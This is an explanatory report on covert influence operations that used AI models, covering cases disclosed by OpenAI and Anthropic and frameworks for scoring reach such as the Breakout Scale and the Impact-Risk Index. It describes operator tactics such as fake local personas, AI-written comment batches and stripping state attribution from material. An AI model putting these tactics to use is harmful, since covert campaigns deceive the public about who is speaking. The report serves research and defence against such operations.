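# AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Measured Reach and Perceived Impact

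## What is an AI-enabled influence operation, and who discloses them?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public debate or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state media and political campaigns run them, as do private firms that sell covert campaigns to clients (influence-as-a-service). The material usually looks ordinary, such as comments under a news story, articles on a website that poses as a local newspaper, or posts by invented citizens. An operation is AI-enabled when the people running it use an AI model for any part of the work, from writing the posts to tidying up the report for the client.

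Since 2024, companies that make AI models have regularly published reports on influence operations they caught and blocked. Most of these operations reached only small audiences. But how far an operation spread, what it changed, and how much AI contributed to either are separate questions, and answering one rarely answers the others.

Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, pointed out that the field lacked common terms, and the definitions of influence operations that AI companies use today still differ on borderline cases. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers deceptive attempts to shape opinion or political outcomes by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. The definition in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is broader. It includes efforts to deceive or distort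 as well as covert ones, and treats concealment as typical but not required. A state broadcaster that lies under its own name might meet Anthropic's definition, but it would not meet OpenAI's because viewers can see who is talking to them.

Concealment is the more useful test, and Anthropic's own example depends on it. Someone creates a hundred fake profiles, each posing as a private citizen of the same country, and for a week uses them all to push one political view. The view may be respectable, but readers cannot tell that one organiser wrote all the posts.

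The same test separates influence operations from open propaganda. Rybar is a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one ChatGPT user wrote posts that were published under the Rybar brand, as well as batches of English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared tie to Rybar. The posts are open propaganda, but the comments are covert because they hide the tie to Rybar. Operators can also make open propaganda covert. Anthropic caught several telling its model, Claude, to remove the state's name from material before republishing it.

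An influence operation can carry the same message as honest persuasion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes posts saying that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Many Americans worry about this, and the posts linked to legitimate news stories. The posts were deceptive because their writers, who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans.

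Misinformation spread in good faith also differs from an influence operation, because the person passing on the false content believes it and hides nothing. Influence operations often involve such people, though. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appear to have controlled through an invented identity. The local staff did their research sincerely and seem to have had no idea who they worked for. The centre was still part of an influence operation because its organisers hid their identity.

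### One operation, step by step

After Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian and alleged cult leader, was arrested in Argentina, people in several countries began defending him online. OpenAI nicknamed the operation "Trolling Stone" because some of its accounts heckled the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone over an unflattering article. The operation was small and fairly crude, which makes it easy to follow.

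The operation began with a set of instructions sent to a collaborator in Pakistan. Each fake account was to post 20 times a day. OpenAI connected the collaborator's part of the work to a for-hire actor. The collaborator asked ChatGPT for help carrying out the instructions, and a Russian-speaking user had it translate another set into English. Other operators have used AI much more heavily for planning. Anthropic found them using Claude to write doctrine manuals, build databases of targets and compile dossiers on opponents, work that would otherwise need an office of staff.

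The group then produced short articles on general Argentinian news, plus pieces about Rudnev that it had ChatGPT translate from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. AI most obviously helps with this kind of writing. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which describes the first batch of operations it exposed, OpenAI found that its models let operators produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have alone.

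The group published the articles on six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, all registered within two days in October 2025. Four of the Pages showed their administrators' locations, which were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Models can help make fakes like these more convincing. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes an operation focused on Azerbaijan and its neighbours that used models to write biographies for its fake accounts.

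The group distributed its articles on the Pages and on Facebook, YouTube and Medium accounts about the Rudnev case. Other ChatGPT users in the network wrote comments on the articles, and various accounts posted these comments. AI can do clerical work at this stage too. The staff behind the data-centre posts had ChatGPT write code for managing accounts on several platforms.

AI may make a post more readable or better suited to its target, but it cannot directly supply real readers. The Pages typically had a few hundred followers and their posts drew single-digit engagement. Some of the articles did appear in regional news outlets, though OpenAI could not establish how they got there. AI can also imitate an audience, and most of the operation's comments were replies to its own articles. OpenAI's 2024 disclosure distinguished this from attracting real engagement, which none of those earlier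 operations had done to any meaningful degree.

The last step was reporting back to the organisers. The instructions to Pakistan required daily progress updates. Operators elsewhere have used AI for this step too. A ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement had the model polish periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". Such reports are useful evidence of an operation's methods but poor evidence of its success, because, as Wanless (2020) observed in *On Disinformation*, the people behind a campaign have an interest in claiming that it worked. When OpenAI checked one of the Chinese reports, on a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, it found the hashtag that the operators claimed to have launched, but the accompanying YouTube videos had single-digit views.

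That campaign is also relevant to uplift, which is what AI adds to an operation compared with the same operation run without it. The user first asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first batch relied on AI alone; they also used manually written text and memes copied from elsewhere. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), published before any of these disclosures, stressed that influence operations do not need AI models to succeed. AI use shows how the operators worked, but investigators seldom have the comparison needed to tell whether they would have done worse without it.

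### Who discloses, and what they can see

AI companies, social media platforms, independent researchers and governments all expose influence operations, and they work from different evidence.

An AI company can see an operator's prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI calls this an intermediate position, because operators typically turn to a model after they have acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish anything. Internet and email providers can see earlier traces of the operation, and platforms can see later ones. Anthropic can sometimes block an operation while it is still being built, but it loses its direct view when the operation goes live. Its investigators then depend on public sources and data from other companies. OpenAI has likewise acknowledged that it does not always know how its models' output is distributed, so its staff search the internet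 for posts that match text the model wrote.

Even the production side is only partly visible to AI companies. Many requests are ordinary on their own, such as translating a text or building a website, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of threat activity in this "gray zone". Operators also use models from more than one company. One user who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT had it draft image prompts for Google's Gemini. The Chinese "cyber special operations" reportedly ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines, where AI companies cannot see the prompts.

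A platform can see which accounts posted, when they were created, who administers a page, how many people followed it and how often a post appeared on a screen. It usually encounters an operation only after the material is in circulation. It has no direct way to know whether a model wrote a post, or which one, and it sees only the activity on its own service.

Independent researchers and journalists rely mostly on publicly available evidence, and sometimes on sources close to the operators. Anthropic first found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which also confirmed the identities of people involved. Governments can add evidence from criminal investigations. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of running fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad, and its complaint described their methods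 in detail.

Often, an operation's websites and accounts can be linked only after several of these parties publish. In August 2024, Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation, Storm-2035. OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to identify ChatGPT accounts, and found that the same people were also writing for X and Instagram. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected that campaign to Storm-2035 before.

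None of this evidence shows whether an operation changed what people believe. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* sorts possible countermeasures into four stages: model design, model access, content dissemination, and belief formation. AI companies have records from the second stage and platforms have records from the third, but neither has records from the fourth.

### How the AI companies' reporting began

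Platforms were publishing such findings well before AI companies did. In August 2023, for example, Meta attributed the Chinese network Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, which dealt mainly with hacking.

OpenAI published its first disclosure about influence operations on 30 May 2024 (Goldstein and DiResta, 2024, *Propagandists are using AI too*). It had cut off five operations within three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one run by a commercial company in Israel. OpenAI reported that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. It rated none of the five above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far an operation has spread.

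Regular reports followed. By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag et al., 2025) put the total since February 2024 at over 40. Both totals include hacking, and the later one also includes scams, so neither is a count of influence operations alone. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. Its first covered a single influence-as-a-service network, while its September 2026 report covers nine influence operations with targets on six continents. OpenAI also published shorter reports on particular campaigns, including *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which covers the Latin American research centre and an Iranian network of fake journalists.

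### From output to behaviour

A disclosed operation can look enormous or trivial depending on which number the reader considers. An operation produces output, and some of it reaches real people (exposure). Some of those people read or watch it (attention). Some of them may then come to believe something they otherwise would not have (belief), and some may act on it, for example by voting differently or changing a policy (behaviour). Reach measures exposure. Engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares, is a rough sign of attention. Persuasive effect covers only changes in belief and behaviour.

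An operation that publishes a lot does not necessarily reach many people. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news websites to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified had drawn little observable engagement.

In the Rybar case, a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The likeliest explanation for the gap is the size of the accounts. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same model wrote them all in response to the same request. It suggests that the operation's reach depended mainly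 on the accounts it could post from.

Exposure does not guarantee attention either. A view counter records only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. Replies and shares are imperfect evidence of attention because fake accounts produce them too. Readers who do pay attention may not change their beliefs, because they may already agree with the post or may not believe it.

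The losses between reach and changed behavior multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a post reaches 200,000 people, one in ten reads it, one in a hundred of those readers changes their mind, and one in ten of those acts differently. Then 20 people act differently. If each of the three fractions could be three times higher or lower, which would be good precision in this field, the number could be anywhere from fewer than one to 540, even though the reach figure is exact.

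Low reach is better evidence of little impact than high reach is of large impact, because a post cannot change the minds of people who never saw it. But a small audience can matter if it includes an editor who reprints the story, and an operation meant to frighten a single dissident needs to reach only that person.

Operators are most tempted to skip showing that attention led to a change in behaviour. Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian operative now in prison, claimed to have worked on presidential elections in nine Latin American countries, and judged his success partly by how fast the rumours he planted spread. Wanless objected that so many things affect a vote that this is weak evidence of influence. On her account, proving an effect would take a baseline for comparison, a reason to connect the operation to a specific change, and a way to track that change in the audience. Disclosures rarely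 contain any of these, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, October 2026) still treated it as an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

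## How is an operation's reach scored?

Investigators can rarely show what an operation changed, so they usually report how far its material spread. OpenAI rates this from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) while he was director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. He later co-authored OpenAI's threat reports.

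### Why the scale leaves out belief

Nimmo thought that investigators working on a live operation had no practical way to measure whether it was changing minds, partly because they seldom know what the operators want. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston over an Islamic centre, and its invitation to the anti-Muslim rally encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. When the agency's role became public in 2017, Nimmo and others took the operation for a success, but the operators may have been pleased to get anyone onto the street or disappointed that there was no violence.

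Even when an operation's goal is known, measuring a change in opinion would take polls before, during and after the campaign. Comments on social media are a poor replacement because they leave out people who saw a post and did not react. Operations also tend to focus on large subjects, such as the Hong Kong protests or a presidential candidate, where people's views have many other causes. Investigators usually find an operation when it is already running, so they have no earlier measurement to compare with.

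Adding up views or likes doesn't reliably measure an operation's reach. According to news reports, the Internet Research Agency's posts might have reached up to 126 million Facebook users in the United States. Nimmo accepted that the figure showed a big operation, but it excluded the agency's material on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, as well as amplification by fake accounts. Totals across platforms can also mislead. The agency posted over nine million tweets between 2014 and 2017, but more were in Russian than in English. Nimmo also distrusted comparisons with the audiences of real news outlets, because investigators can end up choosing an outlet that makes their discovery look important.

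He settled for measuring whether an operation's material reaches a community, a precondition for changing what that community believes. Outsiders can follow the material from one community to the next because posts, news articles and public statements are visible as soon as they appear, and other researchers can check them. The rating therefore estimates potential impact and, as with any measure of reach, a low rating is more informative than a high one.

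### The two questions and the six categories

In an essay for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), Nimmo reduced the scale to two questions, how many communities see the material and how many platforms it is on. A community is a group of like-minded people, such as a Facebook group or a local newspaper's readers, who get their news or other content from a common source. Platforms include social networks, traditional media and the statements of famous people.

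Investigators first look for the place where the operators planted the material, which Nimmo calls the insertion point. He avoided the usual term "target audience" because it implies that investigators know whom the operators meant to reach. Investigators then look for breakout moments, when the material spreads organically from the insertion point into a new community. Fake accounts repeating each other's posts do not count as a breakout.

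| Category | Rule | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | 15,000 tweets attacking Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within a couple of hours |
| 2 | One platform, several communities; or several platforms, but no spread beyond the insertion points | Spamouflage in 2019, with hundreds of accounts on three platforms that got reactions only from each other |
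| 3 | Several platforms, with breakouts on them, but no mainstream media coverage | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media report the material | A fake Iranian-run website's story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other high-profile figure repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
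| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee in 2016, after which the committee's chair resigned |

Operations rarely stay in Category 3 for long, because journalists soon notice a story that real people are sharing on several platforms. Nimmo ranked celebrities, including politicians, above newspapers because a politician's remark usually brings coverage from many outlets at once, and a pop star can reach people who don't follow the news.

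An operation can skip categories. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, but real users almost always ignored them, which kept it in Category 2. Then, before the 2019 British election, the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiled trade documents that the operation had planted online, which moved the operation straight to Category 5. Ratings can also fall. Nimmo advises investigators to rate a long campaign moment by moment.

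He later tightened the rule for Category 6. In 2020, any call for violence qualified, because he wanted investigators to treat such operations as an imminent threat until they had evidence otherwise. In the 2022 essay, an operation that has not yet had a real-world effect qualifies only if it poses a credible risk of one, with a specific plan and an apparent ability to carry it out.

### An invented operation, step by step

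Suppose a firm wants to stop a coastal town from building a desalination plant. It invents 30 residents, has an AI model write their biographies and posts, and uses their accounts to claim in a Facebook group for local anglers that the plant will poison the fishing grounds. The claim stays in the group, so the operation is Category 1, even if every angler believes it.

A real angler then shares the post in a Facebook group for parents. The claim is on one platform but has reached a second community, so the operation moves to Category 2. The operation would also have been rated Category 2 if the firm had repeated the claim on X and Telegram and no real people had responded.

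But in this case, X and Telegram users respond and pass the claim between environmental groups and groups that dislike the town council (Category 3). The regional newspaper prints a short item about the anglers' fears without checking the claim (Category 4). A singer with 800,000 followers reposts the item (Category 5). Finally, the council postpones its vote on the plant and mentions the fishing grounds as a reason (Category 6).

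A month later the firm starts a rumour about the mayor, which nobody outside the anglers' group repeats, so it rates as Category 1. A fair description of the whole operation would mention both its usual low rating and the one time it reached the top category.

An outsider could check almost every step in this story from public evidence. But nobody has asked the residents what they think about the plant, and the council may have wanted a delay anyway for budget reasons.

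### What the rating can hide

The rules set no minimum audience. If a newspaper prints the claim about the plant on an inside page, the operation jumps from Category 1 to Category 4, even if the claim has spread nowhere else outside the anglers' group and nobody reads the article. The notes to Nimmo's 2020 paper narrow the rule a little. The outlet's primary function must not be online publishing, which excludes web-only news sites, and the material must appear in the outlet's main form of publication, not just in its Twitter feed. A small newspaper or a local radio station still qualifies. Nimmo justifies Category 4 on the grounds that coverage brings the claim to new audiences. An unread article does not do this, but investigators seldom know how many people read a particular article, so the scale uses publication as a proxy for readership.

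If the firm paid the newspaper to run the article, the spread was not organic, and the newspaper is, strictly speaking, another insertion point. But a paid placement and an editor's honest mistake can look identical from the outside. OpenAI ran into this problem with the Rudnev articles in regional outlets.

Total engagement can also make an operation's reach seem greater than it is. In 2019, journalists described a pro-Trump clickbait network on Facebook, run by a Ukrainian man, as "massive" because of its total engagement. Nimmo put it in Category 1 because it existed only on Facebook and its engagement seemed to come from one community, though a large one. He argued that the network mostly reached people who already agreed with it. That is reasonable, but the rating depends on how the investigator defines a community. An investigator who counted evangelical Trump supporters and gun owners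 separately would have put the network in Category 2 using the same data.

In 2020 Nimmo counted negative reporting on an operation as a breakout, because it can still introduce the operation to a new audience. Under that rule, a newspaper could raise an operation's rating by exposing it. By 2022 he was describing Category 4 as uncritical reporting by mainstream media, but he still warned investigators that careless publicity could push an operation up the scale.

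A dangerous operation can score a 6, the top category, even if few people saw it. Nimmo placed the Houston rallies in Category 6 despite their tiny turnout, because investigators who had spotted the plan beforehand would have needed to act urgently. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means the top category does not measure spread. The rule about policy responses also requires a judgement about cause, since an operation must *trigger* the response, and Nimmo had considered that kind of claim too difficult to establish while an operation is under way.

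The ratings do not depend on whether a campaign used AI, so they cannot show uplift from AI. The desalination campaign would receive the same ratings if the firm's staff had written every post by hand. The scale is also coarse. In 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign promoting the International Burke Institute and placed it at the low end of Category 3, although most of the posts drew few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Nimmo's published rules do not divide categories into low and high ends, so OpenAI added that qualification itself to convey that the audience was small.

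### The Impact-Risk Index

The Breakout Scale suits whole operations, but researchers often have only one false story to assess. Miguel (2022) wrote that applying the scale to a single hoax is complex and often unfeasible, and devised the Impact-Risk Index for EU DisinfoLab, a European group that studies disinformation. The index scores one claim at a time on eight indicators. Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) revised it to factor in AI and coordinated fake accounts.

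Researchers give the claim points on each of eight indicators, divide the points by that indicator's maximum, and average the results to get a final score from 0 to 1. Scores up to 0.25 mean low risk, up to 0.50 moderate, up to 0.75 high, and above 0.75 "alarming".

The table below applies the index to three invented cases. The first is the desalination claim just after the newspaper item. At that point the claim has 40,000 views and 1,500 shares and reactions, includes text and images, and urges people to object to the council. The second is the variant in which the claim stays in the anglers' group, as text only, until the newspaper prints an item that nobody reads. The third is a single image that calls for a boycott and gets two million views and 150,000 reactions inside one Facebook community.

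| Indicator and available points | Plant claim | Unread item | Viral image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: 0–3, plus 1 for AI-generated replies | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Views: 0–3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Platforms: 0–2 (Telegram or TikTok earns 2 at once), plus 1 for AI-run accounts and 1 for suspected coordination | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Languages: 0–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mainstream media: 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who spread it: 0–2, plus 1 for undisclosed AI personas | 1 | 1 | 0 |
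| Format: 0–2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Call to action: repeats the engagement points | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Final score** | 0.43 (moderate) | 0.20 (low) | 0.31 (moderate) |
| **Breakout Scale** | Category 4 | Category 4 | Category 1 |

The index separates the unread newspaper item from the claim people were sharing, which the Breakout Scale cannot do. It also ranks the viral image above the newspaper item, while the scale puts the image three categories below. The better ordering depends on the purpose, since the newspaper item matters more to someone worried that a false story will reach new communities, and the image matters more to someone counting exposed people.

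The index also has an arbitrary element, because averaging gives every indicator the same weight. One mention in a mainstream outlet adds as much to the score as a rise from under 10,000 views to over a million. Miguel Serrano and colleagues chose averaging to avoid imposing weights, but it imposes equal ones, and they offer no evidence that equal weights reflect real impact.

The points for AI are a bigger problem for anyone interested in uplift. Two claims could have the same views, shares and platforms, and both appear in several languages and formats. If the operators of one did everything by hand and the other used AI-generated replies, AI-run accounts, AI translation, undisclosed AI personas and photorealistic AI images, the second would score about 0.23 higher, nearly the width of a risk band, although it spread no further. The updated scoring therefore builds in the assumption that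 AI makes a claim more dangerous, which researchers would want to test. The extra point for AI personas, for example, rests on the argument that people more readily believe what they take to be a real human. That is plausible, but it applies equally to a fake resident invented by a staff member, and the scoring gives no extra point for that.

### Other frameworks, and a toolkit for AI

Researchers have several other frameworks to choose from, though few of them produce a score. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, written in September 2025 for the EU-funded project vera.ai, compared six, including the scale and the index:

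- ABCDE, which describes a campaign by its actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. "Degree" covers reach, including spread across platforms and pickup by the media. "Effect" covers harms such as polarisation or risks to public health.
- DISARM, a catalogue of the techniques of disinformation operators and of the people who counter them. It deals with engagement on social media and, separately, with changes in the audience's knowledge, attitudes or behaviour.
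- The CIB Detection Tree, a guide to recognising coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts that work together deceptively. It mostly relies on audience and interaction figures, and gives less weight to effects on the target.
- The Response-Impact Framework, which concerns countermeasures. It covers whether a response limited the spread of a false story and whether it left the public better informed.

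Only the Breakout Scale and the Impact-Risk Index have specific indicators, thresholds and a scoring system. EU DisinfoLab created the index, so it was partly judging its own work, but the difference is clear enough from the frameworks themselves. The others mention changes in belief and behaviour but include no way to measure them. The survey also found that most of the frameworks don't clearly separate potential impact, which researchers infer from digital traces, from "effective" impact, meaning changed attitudes or actions offline.

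These scoring methods favour operations that leave a public trail. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the Breakout Scale works well for operations that seek to go viral and poorly for those that do not need wide exposure. Its toolkit adds three dimensions to the assessment, and its case studies are operations whose impact the scale captures badly. Anthropic had already called for new measures in 2025, after it exposed an influence-as-a-service network built on relationships rather than viral posts.

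If an operator's chatbot talks privately with 500 people, no post spreads, so Nimmo's scale has nothing to rate. Nimmo did allow for operations that approach individuals, such as an Iranian one whose fake journalists asked real people for interviews. But the scale counts such an approach only as an insertion point, so an operation that won over its target and went no further would stay at the bottom.

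The second dimension is community integration. A fake member who spends a year becoming a trusted voice in one group may have more sway there than a stranger's viral post, even if nothing the member writes spreads beyond the group. The third is information inherent to models, which probably means the claims or slants built into a model. These can reach users through the model's answers without anyone publishing a post.

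The Breakout Scale does have these gaps, but filling them means giving up some of its main advantage, which is that its evidence is easy to check. Anyone can look up whether a newspaper printed a story, but private conversations are visible mainly to the companies that host them, and judging how much a community trusts one of its members takes long observation. The paper also aims to assess uplift, which would still require a comparison with the same operation run without AI.

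### Visibility or effect?

A more radical objection is that measures of spread do not measure influence at all. *Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026), a paper for the French business school SKEMA's think tank, argues that influence should mean a change in behaviour compared with what people would probably have done without the operation. It treats views, shares and recurring storylines as intermediate signs at best, and compares relying on them to judging a cyberattack by counting packets of network traffic instead of assessing the damage to the business.

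Langlois-Berthelot and Janin's case is strongest on how to respond. Suppose officials publicly deny a rumour and it then fades. The denial may have worked, but the news cycle may also have moved on, or a platform may have removed the accounts behind the rumour. The denial may even have introduced the rumour to people who had never heard it. Officials cannot tell from spread figures alone which of these happened. They would need an estimate of what would have happened if they had said nothing, and Langlois-Berthelot and Janin want every evaluation to include one.

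Their definition is less strict than it first appears, because the behaviours they suggest measuring include trusting a source, which is closer to an attitude. Their demand for a comparison matters more than their distinction between behaviour and belief. An experiment that compared changes in opinion with those in a control group would meet most of their concerns.

Investigators almost never have the data to measure an operation's actual impact. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin concede that control groups are rarely available, since nobody assigns people at random to see a hostile campaign. Academic research has not filled this gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only nine of the 86 papers it reviewed on generative AI claimed to measure impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies on limited topics, such as whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work or whether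 seeing it affected their memory. Nimmo never claimed that his scale could measure impact, and he wrote in his 2022 essay that doing so would require later analysis of much larger data sets.

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin propose a substitute, a "synthetic population" on which analysts can compare a campaign with its absence. They cite as a precedent a method that economists used to estimate the effect of California's tobacco programme. The precedent offers limited support, because the economists estimated what would have happened without the programme from real data on other American states, whereas an investigator seldom knows which places or people an online operation left untouched. Simulated people react according to the modeller's assumptions, so the estimate is only as good as those assumptions. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates AI-enabled campaigns and compares them with matched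 baselines, makes no claim about real-world persuasion. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin accept that their approach would not provide certainty, and want to test such models on past crises first.

The Breakout Scale remains more practical for urgent decisions, because investigators may have to choose a response within days, long before anyone could estimate an operation's effect. Nimmo suggests that they keep watching a Category 1 or 2 operation, report a Category 3 operation to the platforms without publicity that might bring it into the news, and consider exposing a Category 5 or 6 operation immediately.

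But Langlois-Berthelot and Janin give a reason not to assume that a low-rated operation is harmless. Most people who see a campaign are far from changing their behavior, so a small group already close to acting can matter more than a large audience. Their examples include employees tempted to ignore a security procedure and journalists undecided about how to frame a story. An operation that reached only 50 such people in one private group would be in Category 1.

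## How far did the disclosed operations reach?

Between February and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published five reports that rate 15 operations on the Breakout Scale. Most of the 15 had small audiences. The few that reached more people generally did so through a newspaper, a broadcaster or an account that already had a following.

The table starts with the highest ratings. OpenAI gave two Chinese campaigns a joint rating, so they share a row.

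| Operation and discloser | Who ran it | What AI did | Output | Observed audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, OpenAI | Russian operators working on Latin America | Mostly internal reports; some forged documents and audio scripts | Hoaxes, and a front research centre with over 60 articles | Press stories in Peru and Poland; fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, OpenAI | Operators in Iran, probably for hire | Polished articles, wrote pitches to editors and comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers; few reactions | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
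| Central African radio, Anthropic | A Russian-speaking operative in Bangui | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily content for a local station | FM listeners (number unknown), Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| No Bell, OpenAI | A user probably in Russia | Wrote articles and posts | Articles on African news sites; fake news Pages on Facebook | Largest Page had about 3,000 followers | Low 4 |
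| Trolling Stone, OpenAI | A scattered pro-Rudnev network, partly for hire | Wrote and translated articles, wrote comments | Six fake news Pages; some articles in Argentinian outlets | A few hundred followers per Page; single-digit engagement | Low 4 |
| Fish Food, OpenAI | Users linked to Rybar | Wrote posts and comments | Posts on X and Telegram | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Top of 3 |
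| International Burke Institute, OpenAI | Russian operators | Wrote promotional posts | A fake think tank, promoted on five platforms | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Iranian state bodies, Anthropic | Three propaganda institutions | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Campaigns in six languages | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| Bangladeshi fake news, Anthropic | One supporter of the Awami League party | Wrote over 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Automated videos and livestreams | Several channels; no sign of spread beyond them | 3 |
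| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, Anthropic | An operator tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, dossiers and UN testimony | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Posts on several platforms | 3 |
| Seventy-site network, Anthropic | A French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform, Anthropic | A technology company in Istanbul | Built software, rewrote news, invented dossiers | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Millions of views on the operators' own dashboard, unverified | 2 |
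| Iranian exile opposition, Anthropic | Staff of opposition media | Impersonated an activist, profiled targets | Private chats, Instagram accounts, broadcasts | The movement's own channels | 2 |
| Kenyan tweets, Anthropic | One political marketer | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Posts praising a minister | No real people, as far as Anthropic could tell | 1 |
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs, OpenAI | Two groups of Chinese operators | Wrote comments, made images | Posts about electricity bills and US tariffs | Little or no engagement | 1 |

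### How firm the ratings are

Ten of these 15 operations rate 3 or higher, whereas none of the five in OpenAI's first batch, in May 2024, rated above 2. Operators may have become better at reaching people. The difference may also reflect which cases the companies choose to publish, since Anthropic wrote that it had picked the most notable and novel ones.

Some of the middle ratings look generous as well. Under Nimmo's rules, an operation on several platforms stays in Category 2 unless its material spreads beyond the places where the operators planted it. Anthropic applied this rule to the French agency and the Malaysian platform. But it gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3, although it had found no evidence that the videos reached anyone outside the channels that posted them. It also gave the campaign for the Emirates a 3 because the campaign ran on several platforms. A stricter reader would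 put both in Category 2.

OpenAI may have rated the data-centre campaign too low. It wrote that the operators' posts appeared on multiple platforms but rated the activity as confined to one. The correct rating might be 2, but the posts got almost no response.

In its summary of trends, Anthropic listed ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the Emirati case, it wrote that it could not confirm whether any of the testimony had reached its intended audience. If two speakers did read out a government's text as their own at the United Nations, the operation reached a forum that very few operations reach, despite its unimpressive record on social media.

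The ratings are also a poor guide to audience size. OpenAI rated Trolling Stone above Fish Food because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. Trolling Stone's typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions, while a single tweet from Fish Food got over 150,000 views.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

Fish Food is OpenAI's name for the work that ChatGPT users did for the Rybar network and for accounts with no declared tie to it. As part of this work, one user requested seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. The most viewed of the six had over 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57.

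OpenAI attributed the gap mainly to the size of the accounts, but follower numbers do not explain all of it. The top tweet got roughly one view for every four of its account's more than 600,000 followers, while the small account's tweet got roughly one for every 15 of its 827. X may have recommended the top tweet to people who did not follow the account, or the small account's followers may have been less active or more often fake. The tweets were also worded differently, and whoever distributed them may have saved the best one for the biggest account. OpenAI could not establish how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts. It counted the followers on 26 January 2026, and the numbers may have been different when the tweets were posted.

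The six tweets cannot show whether AI raised or lowered the audience, because the batch contains no human-written tweets for comparison. If the large account usually gets 150,000 views for a tweet its owner writes, using ChatGPT added nothing to the reach of this one. If the account usually gets 50,000, the AI-written tweet did three times as well as normal.

An investigator could get closer to an answer by comparing each account's AI-written posts with its other posts on similar subjects. OpenAI noticed that the accounts also seemed to publish text that its models had not written, so this comparison may be possible. However, another company's model might have written those other posts.

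AI more likely helped by saving work. One prompt produced the same message in different wording for six accounts, which made them look like six people who happened to agree. On Telegram, four channels posted texts from another batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two. Readers would have seen one channel responding to another, although a single ChatGPT user had produced both sides. View counts don't measure any of this, and a human writer could have done it in an hour or so.

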